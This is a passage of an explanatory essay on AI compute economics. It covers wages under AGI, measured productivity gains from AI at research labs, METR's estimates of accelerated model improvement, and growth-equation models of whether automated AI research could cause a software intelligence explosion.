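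OpenAI's figures implied a price of at least $300 for an agent's workday. At September's rent of $3.28 an hour, $300 would pay for about 90 hours on an H100, so to justify its price, each agent has to be worth at least 90 chip-hours of experiments a day. The $300 doesn't include the agent's own experiments, which made up most of the bill in METR's speedrun test, although that test was rather wasteful.

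If better inference software halves the compute each agent needs but doesn't affect experiments, the production function gives the same arithmetic as before with the inputs swapped. A laboratory that had divided its chips equally and had no human staff would raise agents' share to 67% at σ = 2, keep it at 50% at σ = 1 and cut it to 41% at σ = 0.5. In the last case, it would still run about 1.7 times as many agents, but it would move some of the freed chips to experiments, which have become the scarcer input. If the software also halved the compute each experiment needs, the split wouldn't change.

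Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes an estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once using leading models. No laboratory will have anything like that many agents doing research, because paying customers and experiments also need that memory.

### Can scarce compute keep people employed?

If every chip has several valuable uses, it may make sense to leave some work to people even when AI does it better. This is David Ricardo's argument from comparative advantage, which economists normally apply to trade between countries. Benzell and Fradkin's *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* uses the example of people and ants to explain that even a vastly more capable AI has opportunity costs, so it might still gain from trading with a weaker party.

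In an example with invented numbers, a server rents for $200 an hour and can produce either 100 data analyses or 20 reports in that time, while a person can produce one of either. The server is faster at both, but each report it writes displaces five analyses, whereas each report the person writes displaces only one. The laboratory therefore does best by starting the person on reports and leaving the analyses to the server.

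The person has a job, but the cost of using the server limits their pay. On the server, an analysis costs the laboratory $2 and a report costs $10, so nobody will pay the person more than $10 an hour to write reports. Comparative advantage has raised the most they can earn from $2 to $10 an hour, but can't raise it further. If chips become scarce and the server's rent doubles, the limit rises to $20. If better software then doubles the server's output, the limit falls back to $10.

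Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works this out for a whole economy with artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do all valuable work given enough compute. The amount of any kind of work that gets done is

X = L + Q ÷ α

where L is human labour, Q is the compute assigned to that work and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of labour. Hiring a person for a unit of work frees α units of compute, so the wage can't stay above α times the price of compute.

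Restrepo also explains why people and AI don't simply specialise in different jobs. Suppose AI did half of the essential tasks and people did the other half. As compute grew, only AI's half would produce more, and the shortage of output from the human half would hold back the economy. Employers would then use compute for those tasks too. People could still do them, but the cost of doing the same work with compute would set their pay. Some inessential work might remain entirely human because it pays too little to justify the compute.

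Restrepo argues that average wages would still end up higher than before AGI, although labour's share of national income would go to zero. The limit depends on α. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, equivalent to 10 to 1,000 H100s. At September's rent, that would set the limit between $33 and $3,280 an hour. Agents that cost about $38 an hour already put it near the bottom of that range for the work they can do reliably. In Restrepo's model α eventually stops falling. If α kept falling instead, the limit would fall too, unless compute became more expensive at the same rate.

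Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, are less confident about wages. They build on an argument, which they credit partly to a 2001 paper by Robin Hanson, that if a machine can do all human work at some fixed cost, rising wages will eventually make it worth building. Once that happens, investing in more machines no longer raises wages. In their model, the growth rate of wages then equals that of general productivity minus *a* times that of the machines' productivity, where *a* is capital's weight in production.

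If *a* is one third and machines improve by 49% a year, as AI chips do, general productivity would have to grow about 14% a year just to keep wages level. Technology that makes labour more productive has historically improved by about 2% a year. Trammell and Korinek also show that cheap machines can hurt workers when the equipment that made those workers productive is diverted to the machines. A laboratory could similarly make its engineers less productive by giving the compute they use for experiments to AI agents.

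For now the limit of $38 an hour applies only to particular tasks, and an engineer can earn well over that by doing what agents can't yet do or by checking their work. Trammell and Korinek report Korinek's conjecture that people may stay in demand as the final judges of an AI's values, a job a laboratory might keep for them even if a machine were cheaper.

### Do efficiency gains reduce spending on compute?

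So far, compute spending has risen along with efficiency. Total spending depends on how strongly use responds to price. If the price of useful computation halves, spending falls if use rises by half but grows if use triples. Economists call the increase in use a rebound, and they call it the Jevons paradox when the increase outweighs the saving.

Epoch AI found that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, yet OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

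Customers have similarly used more as prices fell. Nolan reports that price reductions and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, but revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, mostly because usage increased. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense in the first half of 2026 was 3.8 times that of a year earlier.

These figures don't prove that efficiency caused the extra spending, because the models also got better, investors supplied more money, and customers might have bought more even at the old prices. But a company that pays a premium for short-term compute can use any chip it frees. If an engineer saves 0.005% of a $20 billion budget, the laboratory will therefore probably run another $1 million worth of experiments, agents or customer requests on the same chips rather than reduce its bill by $1 million.

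Spending could fall if those uses ran out or investors stopped paying for them, though probably not quickly. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. According to Rijo, these commitments stretch over the next two decades.

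## How much efficiency has AI itself added so far?

Laboratories spend so much on compute that they have good reason to use AI to look for savings. AI has typically saved about 1% of the total on systems that engineers had already tuned carefully, and far more on less polished code. Laboratories also report much larger gains in their own staff's productivity, some as high as eightfold.

These figures measure different things. A saving in compute lowers the cost of running a real system. A task score measures how well a model does a job that someone else has defined and a computer can grade. Counts of code and agent-hours, and employees' estimates of their own productivity, indicate how much work a laboratory does, but they are only indirect evidence of how fast its models improve.

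### Savings in real systems

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by trial and error. An engineer supplies a working program and an automatic way to score it, so the method works only where a computer can grade the result. Gemini models propose changes, the system runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes.

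Google used AlphaEvolve to improve the software that assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job even if its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking machines, which reduces this waste. After deploying the formula across all its data centres, Google measured an average recovery of 0.7% of its total computing resources. On a compute bill of $20 billion a year, that would be worth $140 million, enough to pay 140 engineers $1 million each.

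AlphaEvolve also worked on a kernel, a small program that performs one operation on a chip, in this case multiplying matrices during Gemini's training. The kernel has to divide large matrices into blocks, and the best block size depends on how quickly the chip can calculate and move data. AlphaEvolve's rule for choosing the blocks made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule had, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The kernel must therefore have taken up only about 5% of the training time. By Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process can save no more than the time that part used to take, so even an instantaneous kernel would have saved only about 5%.

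At the rates of software progress estimated earlier, from 57% a year to 3.2-fold, software saves another 1% of compute every three to eight days, so the kernel's 1% saving was worth about a week of progress. Developing the kernel also took days of automated experiments instead of several months of engineers' work, and that saving in labour may have been as valuable as the saving in compute.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year later, lists further uses. Google's engineers now regularly use the system in chip design. In two days it found better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, a job that had taken people months. It also cut by 20% the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models.

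These are selected successes, and Google sells AlphaEvolve to other companies. Still, it makes sense that Klarna halved its training time while Gemini's fell by 1%, since Google's specialists had probably already removed most of the waste from Gemini's code.

Andrej Karpathy, who wrote the small language model nanochat, got a result between these two in March 2026. His "autoresearch" system gives an AI agent the training code for a small model. The agent changes the code, trains the model for about five minutes and keeps the change only if it lowers the model's error on unseen text. According to Fortune (2026), the system ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger but still small model. *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* reports that the time needed to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%.

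Since 2019, better software has cut the cost of matching GPT-2 by a factor of about 1.9 a year. At that rate, an 11% saving takes about two months. The agent found one in two days, but probably no one could repeat this every two days. In METR's speedrun test, the best agents gained only 1% to 1.5% on code that people had already tuned heavily.

### Matrix multiplication in theory and in practice

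The method taught in schools for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> operations, and decades of work had lowered the exponent to about 2.37. In October 2026, OpenAI published a method that takes about *n*<sup>2.25</sup> operations for very large matrices, and outside researchers have since proved the result independently. In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no method can have a lower exponent, with the exponent formalised in the proof checker Lean. Maier (2026) describes both steps in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

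Neural networks spend most of their computation on multiplying matrices, so the saving looks enormous. For *n* = 10,000, the ratio of *n*<sup>3</sup> to *n*<sup>2.25</sup> is *n*<sup>0.75</sup>, or 1,000. But the exponent describes only how the work grows with the size of the matrix. The actual number of operations is

operations = *c* × *n*<sup>2.25</sup>

where *c* is a constant that depends on the method. The method beats the school one only if *n*<sup>0.75</sup> is greater than *c*, which means that *n* has to be greater than *c*<sup>4/3</sup>. With a constant of 100, it would win for matrices wider than about 460, and at *n* = 10,000 it would need a tenth of the operations. With a constant of a million, it would win only for matrices wider than 100 million. One such matrix would take up 20 million gigabytes at two bytes per number, far more than any current model needs. (Both constants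 are invented, but methods with low exponents have usually had very large ones.)

Even with a small constant, a method that saves arithmetic can lose time by moving more data between memory and processor. It may also introduce larger rounding errors, which matter more when chips work with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49, a theoretical saving of 2% and the first improvement in this case for 56 years. It also made a practical saving with the kernel that cut Gemini's training time. The kernel does the same mathematical operation as before, but faster, because it divides the work into blocks that suit the chip.

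### Speed on set tasks

Anthropic asks each model it releases to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

Anthropic warns that the 52-fold figure isn't a real-world training speed-up and that it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. If a program uses its chips at 40% of their theoretical speed, better code for the same calculations can make it at most 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 times as fast. To allow a 52-fold speed-up, the starting code must have run at less than 2% of the theoretical speed, unless much of the gain came from removing unnecessary calculations. No laboratory would spend hundreds of millions of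 dollars on a training run that inefficient.

A large run also has problems that a small test leaves out, such as coordinating thousands of chips and recovering when some fail. And the test measures only how quickly the code runs, so it doesn't capture gains from a better training method that needs fewer calculations.

The test does show how fast the models improved at this kind of work. The best speed-up on the same task rose 17-fold in eleven months, and Mythos Preview's code ran about 13 times as fast as code a person had worked on for four to eight hours. People might do much better with more time, but few laboratories would assign an engineer to this job now.

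Anthropic has also tested how well its models choose the next step in research, which is harder to grade. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed each model only what had happened up to that point and asked what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

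Those percentages are less impressive than they look because Anthropic picked moments when the human had made a poor choice. At 127 other moments, when the human had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So a model might often catch a researcher's mistakes, but replacing the researcher's judgement altogether would probably make things worse.

### Code, agent-hours and employees' own estimates

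In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. By May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Some of the extra code is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would not have paid somebody to spend four years on them, so they did not save four years of labour.

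In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI, on projects they would have done anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because people may not have thought carefully about the question. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report as weak evidence, citing its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also questions the fourfold figure.

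Anthropic has since begun to measure how much of its research and development AI does with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If the percentages refer to the time the work would have taken people, they still had 74% of it to do in August. By Amdahl's law, that alone would let the same staff do 1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as much. Claude also helps with much of the other 74%, which would raise the figure, but the 26% may include tasks that nobody would have bothered with before, which would lower it. The speed of the change is more striking than its size so far. If the share reached 80%, the same calculation would give a fivefold increase.

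OpenAI's research organisation now runs 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. This measures how long agents run, which may include time spent on work that people later discard. OpenAI also reports that the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but its compute had also grown, so the record can't be attributed to agents alone.

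Less obvious data from OpenAI may be better evidence that agents save people time. Researchers post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and as far as OpenAI knows, they aren't asking other people instead. Attendance also fell at several teams' office hours for failing experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Nobody had a reason to exaggerate these numbers. But they concern troubleshooting, and high-level planning is still a tiny fraction of what OpenAI's agents write. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its measures of agent use.

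### Controlled studies of developers

From February to June 2025, METR ran a randomised experiment that measured how AI affected experienced open-source developers' productivity without relying on their own estimates. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%), although the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

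That experiment tested tools from before autonomous coding agents were widely used, so the slowdown it found is out of date. The developers' mistaken estimates are still a reason to discount figures such as Anthropic's factor of four.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for developers who had also taken part in the first experiment (with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for new recruits (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on the time per task in either group.

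METR considers these numbers unreliable and probably too low, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made working without AI less attractive. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to tell how long a task had taken.

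METR has gone back to surveys while it looks for a better study design. In its spring survey, METR (2026) found that technical workers thought AI had made them three times as fast at the median, but had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The gap makes sense if people use AI for a lot of low-value work. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, the same period in which METR's first experiment measured a slowdown. The experiment involved different people, but the comparison suggests that the newer estimates may also be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier result, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

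### From more code to faster progress

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, tried to work out what Anthropic's eightfold increase in code means for research. The simplest version treats a researcher's output as a combination of code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues:

research output = code<sup>β</sup> × other work<sup>1−β</sup>

β is the share of time that went into coding before AI, which Kwa takes to be half. If code increases eightfold and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 8<sup>0.5</sup>, or 2.8.

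This result barely changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work than the formula assumes. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will have moved time from coding to other work. To write eight times as much code in less time, they must code more than 20 times as fast, and the time this frees raises their output about 2.75-fold. If code is a good substitute, they will have spent nearly the whole day coding, so they need to be only about four times as fast, and their output rises about threefold.

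The quality of the code matters more. In METR's first experiment, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is also about 1.8 times as wordy as it used to be, the real increase in code is 4.4-fold and the gain in research output is about twofold. AI may also help with other work, which would raise the estimate. Kwa's central guess is that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive.

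Research also needs compute for experiments, so overall progress speeds up by less than researchers' productivity does. Kwa borrows a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research is proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × compute<sup>0.45</sup>. With the same compute, researchers who are 2.5 times as productive would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. To double the pace, they would have to be 3.5 times as productive.

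Others think it takes more labour than that to double the pace. Redwood Research guesses that it takes about five times as much. It also quotes an Anthropic estimate that it would take roughly ten times the gain the company was seeing, or about 40-fold, but is very sceptical of that estimate. If the exponent is set to match these figures, a 2.5-fold increase in productivity would speed up progress 1.5-fold or 1.2-fold, respectively. The choice of exponent therefore matters about as much as the uncertainty over productivity.

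### How much faster are the models improving?

METR has also tried to measure the pace of progress from the models' benchmark scores. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR worked for eleven weeks with access to the company's internal data. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

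METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. On that basis, AI has raised the pace from 1 to about 1.7, and other causes have added the remaining 0.2. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

The agreement with Kwa's 1.7 is partly a coincidence, because Kwa's number measures only the speed of research. Scores on the index also rise when laboratories train bigger models, and that part of progress has not necessarily sped up. If bigger training runs supplied half of the earlier progress and kept contributing at the same rate, research would have to be 2.8 times as fast as before to bring the total to 1.9 (0.5 + 0.5 × 2.8), which seems too high if Kwa is right.

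METR's other results allow for a smaller acceleration. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. With the same half-and-half assumption, a total acceleration of 1.4 would require research to go 1.8 times as fast, which fits Kwa's estimate much better. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed it.

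Progress can also speed up for reasons mostly unrelated to AI doing research. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, when coding agents barely existed. It links the change to reasoning models and to laboratories' growing use of reinforcement learning. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so the acceleration it measured is in addition to this earlier one.

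Anthropic's estimates are close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's public risk report of August 2026 described the speed-up from AI as large but less than double. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

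With an acceleration of 1.4 to 1.9 times, a year's progress at the old rate now takes six to nine months. An intelligence explosion, as Chan and colleagues define it, would compress several years of progress into that time or less. The measurements mostly cover well-defined tasks with clear answers, on which AI has improved fastest, so progress on messier work may have sped up less. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

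## Do efficiency gains outrun the growing difficulty of finding more?

METR estimates that Anthropic's models now improve 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast as before, but this doesn't show whether the pace will keep rising. Each gain in efficiency lets a laboratory run more AI researchers, but it also uses up an idea, and the remaining ideas tend to be harder to find. Progress keeps accelerating only if the research workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

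Forethought's *Will AI R&amp;D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with an invented laboratory whose stock of chips never changes. At first the chips run one AI researcher, which writes one research paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips run two AI researchers. What happens next depends on how much harder each doubling is than the last:

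- If each doubling takes three times as many papers (2, 6, 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. Progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling.
- If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers (2, 3, 4.5), the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. Progress speeds up, and the arithmetic gives infinite efficiency after eight months.

If each doubling took exactly twice as many papers, every doubling would take two months.

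### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues describe the same contest with an equation that economists often use for innovation:

dA/dt = A<sup>1−β</sup> × E<sup>λ</sup>

A is the quality of software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is research effort, meaning the labour of people or AI systems. The other two symbols are constants:

- λ measures how well researchers can work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast (2<sup>0.5</sup>), because they duplicate some of each other's work or have to wait for each other's results.
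- β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. A higher β means that good software is harder to improve further.

Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate:

growth rate = E<sup>λ</sup> ÷ A<sup>β</sup>

If the number of researchers stays the same, growth slows down as A rises. To keep growth steady, E<sup>λ</sup> has to rise as fast as A<sup>β</sup>. Software quality can then double λ/β times for each doubling of research effort. This ratio is the returns to research effort, *r*. (When effort grows at a steady rate, the yearly effort and the running total double equally often, so *r* applies to both.)

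Full automation makes research effort depend on software quality. Suppose AI systems do all the research and A measures inference efficiency. Doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E = *k*A, where *k* depends on the number of chips. Putting this into the growth rate gives

growth rate = *k*<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>λ−β</sup>

If *r* = λ/β is above 1, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as software improves, whereas growth slows down if *r* is below 1. Each doubling of A takes 2<sup>β−λ</sup> times as long as the one before.

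In Forethought's example, λ is 1 because two AI researchers write twice as many papers as one. In the slowing version, *r* is 0.63, and in the accelerating version it is 1.7.

### Do ideas get harder to find?

The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They compared research effort with results across the American economy and in individual industries, including chipmaking, farming and medicine. They found that it took more and more research to keep progress steady.

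Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) re-examined data for the whole economy in *Estimating Idea Production*. From 1948 to 2014, research effort grew by 5.15% a year, while productivity, or output from a given amount of labour and capital, grew by 1.41%. Dividing productivity growth by research growth gives an *r* of 0.27. Bloom's team estimated 0.32. By these estimates, research effort had to double three or four times for productivity to double once.

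An *r* that low would rule out a software intelligence explosion, but *r* varies widely between fields. Forethought cites an earlier estimate of about 7 for computing hardware and about 5 for AI chips between 2006 and 2022, though it warns that both may be too high. Hardware progress still did not explode, because better chips did not enlarge the workforce that designed them.

The data for the whole economy are also weaker than they look. Research effort and productivity both rose fairly smoothly, with a correlation of 0.974, so it is hard to tell how strongly one drives the other. Erdil and colleagues calculate that, for telling λ and β apart, 67 years of data are equivalent to only about three independent observations. They could not even rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort had no effect on productivity, though few people believe that. AI research has the same problem,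 because the number of authors, compute and efficiency have all grown quickly at the same time.

### How researchers estimate *r* for software

The simplest method is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In computer vision, training efficiency doubled about every nine months from 2012 to 2022, which is 0.92 log points a year. Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by counting the different people who published papers on both computer vision and deep learning. Their ratio implies that this number grew by about 0.64 log points a year, or nearly doubled annually:

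*r* ≈ 0.92 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 1.4

This shortcut is reliable only if both rates have been steady for long enough, so Erdil and colleagues also fitted the growth equation itself, allowing for random variation in progress. They started with possible values for *r* from 0.03 to 37. For computer vision, the data narrowed this to a 90% range of 0.82 to 2.42, with a median of 1.44.

The shortcut can go badly wrong, as computer chess shows. Stockfish is an open-source chess program whose developers publish ratings for successive versions, so Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements instead of a single average trend. They converted ratings into efficiency by counting a 100-point gain as roughly equal to doubling the computer's speed. They measured research effort by the number of tests the developers ran each day on proposed changes.

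Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, and dividing the first rate by the second gives an *r* of 2.4. But the full equation fits the data best with an *r* of only 0.83. At that value, 23% annual growth in testing can sustain efficiency growth of about 19% a year. The 55% growth came from a period when improvements were still relatively easy to find, and it would have slowed.

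The same thing may be happening in vision and language models, but nobody has enough measurements to check. The chess estimate is based on tests, which are closer to experiments than to labour, so it is less relevant to the effect of adding AI researchers. It also has a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could easily be 1.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made newer estimates for AI in 2025, again counting authors. Chan and colleagues rely on these. The table compares them with the earlier ones:

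| Field | Source | Central estimate of *r* | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.58 to 1.07 |
| Linear programming | Erdil and colleagues | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | includes 1 |
| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Erdil and colleagues | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
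| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Logic-problem (SAT) solvers | Erdil and colleagues | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

(The range for chess follows from its standard error.) Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only two of the ranges exclude values below 1. One of those two, for SAT solvers, is weakly supported, because Erdil and colleagues inferred the rate of progress from another paper's remark that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

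### Adjusting the estimates for an explosion

None of these figures applies to a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips and an AI workforce. Forethought started from several of them and allowed for advances that measures of training efficiency don't capture, which gave an *r* of 1 to 4. It then lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2 because compute would no longer be growing.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* sets out a similar adjustment step by step:

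| Adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training makes AI researchers more capable (× 2) | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains (× 1.45) | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers have no larger scale of hardware to explore (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
| Improvements get harder to find by 2030 (− 0.5) | 1.2 |

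Only the starting point is a direct estimate of *r*. The factor of 9/16 comes from image recognition, where efficiency doubled every 9 months when researchers averaged over different levels of performance, but every 16 months when they held the level fixed. The other steps depend more on judgement, and the upward adjustments nearly cancel the downward ones.

The final range for *r* is 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three either side of the median of 1.2, and it implies roughly a 60% chance that *r* is above 1. The range seems a fair reflection of how little anyone knows, but it is not a statistical result like the ranges for vision or chess. The median already allows for fixed experiment compute, so it is not directly comparable with Ho and Whitfill's 1.89.

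### From *r* to a forecast

Chan and colleagues work out how fast progress would accelerate if Ho and Whitfill's estimates still held after full automation. Averaging across computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, or an *r* of about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality would then take 2<sup>1.01−1.40</sup> = 0.76 times as long as the one before.

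They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency. The second takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. For growth to become ten times as fast, software has to double about 8.5 times, which they round up to nine. The total is

4.5 × (1 − 0.76<sup>9</sup>) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

If *r* were 0.8 instead, with λ still at 1.40, β would be 1.75 and each doubling would take 1.27 times as long as the last. The table gives the length of some of the doublings in months:

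| Doubling | *r* = 1.39 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second | 3.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Third | 2.6 | 4.5 | 7.3 |
| Sixth | 1.1 | 4.5 | 15 |
| Ninth | 0.5 | 4.5 | 31 |
| All nine together | 17 | 41 | 129 |

After about 17 months, software would be 512 times as good if *r* is 1.39 but 8 times as good if *r* is 0.8. Both values of *r* are well within the uncertainty of the estimates.

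The 17-month figure also depends heavily on λ, which the data barely constrain. A λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. That is hard to believe, since people who work in parallel usually duplicate some effort, and economists normally assume λ is at most 1. Erdil and colleagues' 90% range for λ in computer vision runs from 0.29 to 6.0. Their method estimates the ratio of λ to β much better than either number alone.

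If *r* stays at 1.39 but λ is lowered to 1, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17. With a λ of 0.6, the value that *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes, it takes about three years. Progress still accelerates in that case, but governments and companies have about twice as long to notice.

However, Chan and colleagues start from today's rate of progress. If full automation suddenly added millions of AI researchers, the first doubling could take much less than 4.5 months. Progress could then be rapid for a while even with an *r* below 1. Forethought gives an example with an *r* of 0.7 in which the first doubling takes a month and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. In that example, software improves about 30-fold in under a year before progress slows to a more ordinary pace.

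If *r* stays above 1 for too long, the equation gives impossible results. With Chan and colleagues' numbers, the doublings get so short that software quality reaches infinity after about 19 months. They acknowledge that this can't happen, because some problems have to be solved one after another and chips can only run so fast. *r* must also fall below 1 as software approaches its physical limits.

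In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) traces the infinity to an assumption that improvements feed back continuously. In practice, researchers have to find an advance, test it and put it into use before it can help with the next one. If each round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, growth can keep accelerating but can't reach infinity by any particular date.

For example, suppose each round adds the square of A to A. In continuous time, this kind of growth reaches infinity in a finite time. With rounds of fixed length, the number of digits in A roughly doubles each round, so A grows extremely fast but stays finite. It would reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds shrank towards zero length quickly enough. Ord thinks this is highly unlikely, and regards accelerating growth without an infinite endpoint as the normal case. An *r* above 1 still means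 that progress speeds up, but the predicted growth is least reliable where the curve is steepest.

### How much can the estimates bear?

Counting authors is a crude way to measure research effort. If the count covers too narrow a field, it leaves out people whose ideas contributed to the progress. The Transformer, for example, uses residual connections, an idea that came from image recognition. If the count is too broad, it includes people who contributed nothing. In either case, it misses researchers at AI companies who don't publish.

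Leaving researchers out of the count biases *r* only if their numbers grew at a different rate from those counted. In the vision calculation, efficiency grew by 0.92 log points a year and the number of authors by 0.64. *r* would be about 2 if the true research effort had grown by 0.45, and 0.92 if it had grown by 1. Erdil and colleagues note that narrow counts tend to grow faster in a young field because they start from a small base, which would make the estimate of *r* too low. But a boom in unpublished company research would make it too high.

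Authors may also move into a field because it is already making progress, in which case the growth in authors is partly a result of that progress. Erdil and colleagues say this could bias their chess estimate in either direction, and they found no good way to correct for it.

Forethought responds to such doubts by noting that estimates from several fields support the same conclusion. This is somewhat reassuring, but most of the estimates count authors the same way, so they could all be wrong for the same reason.

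Growing compute is a more serious problem for people who expect an explosion. It probably biases estimates of *r* upward, because they include gains that came from larger machines rather than from research, such as the Transformer's growing advantage that Gundlach and colleagues measured. Those gains would stop if the number of chips stayed fixed.

The bias could be large enough to reverse the conclusion. By the simple ratio, *r* is proportional to the measured rate of software progress, so an estimate of 1.89 falls below 1 if the rate with fixed compute is less than 53% of the rate used to calculate it. Patel and Han measured 0.45 log points a year with fixed compute, which is 45% of the 0.99 that Ho and colleagues found while compute was growing. Scaling 1.89 by that proportion gives 0.86. This comparison is rough because Patel and Han's experiment left out large models and post-training.

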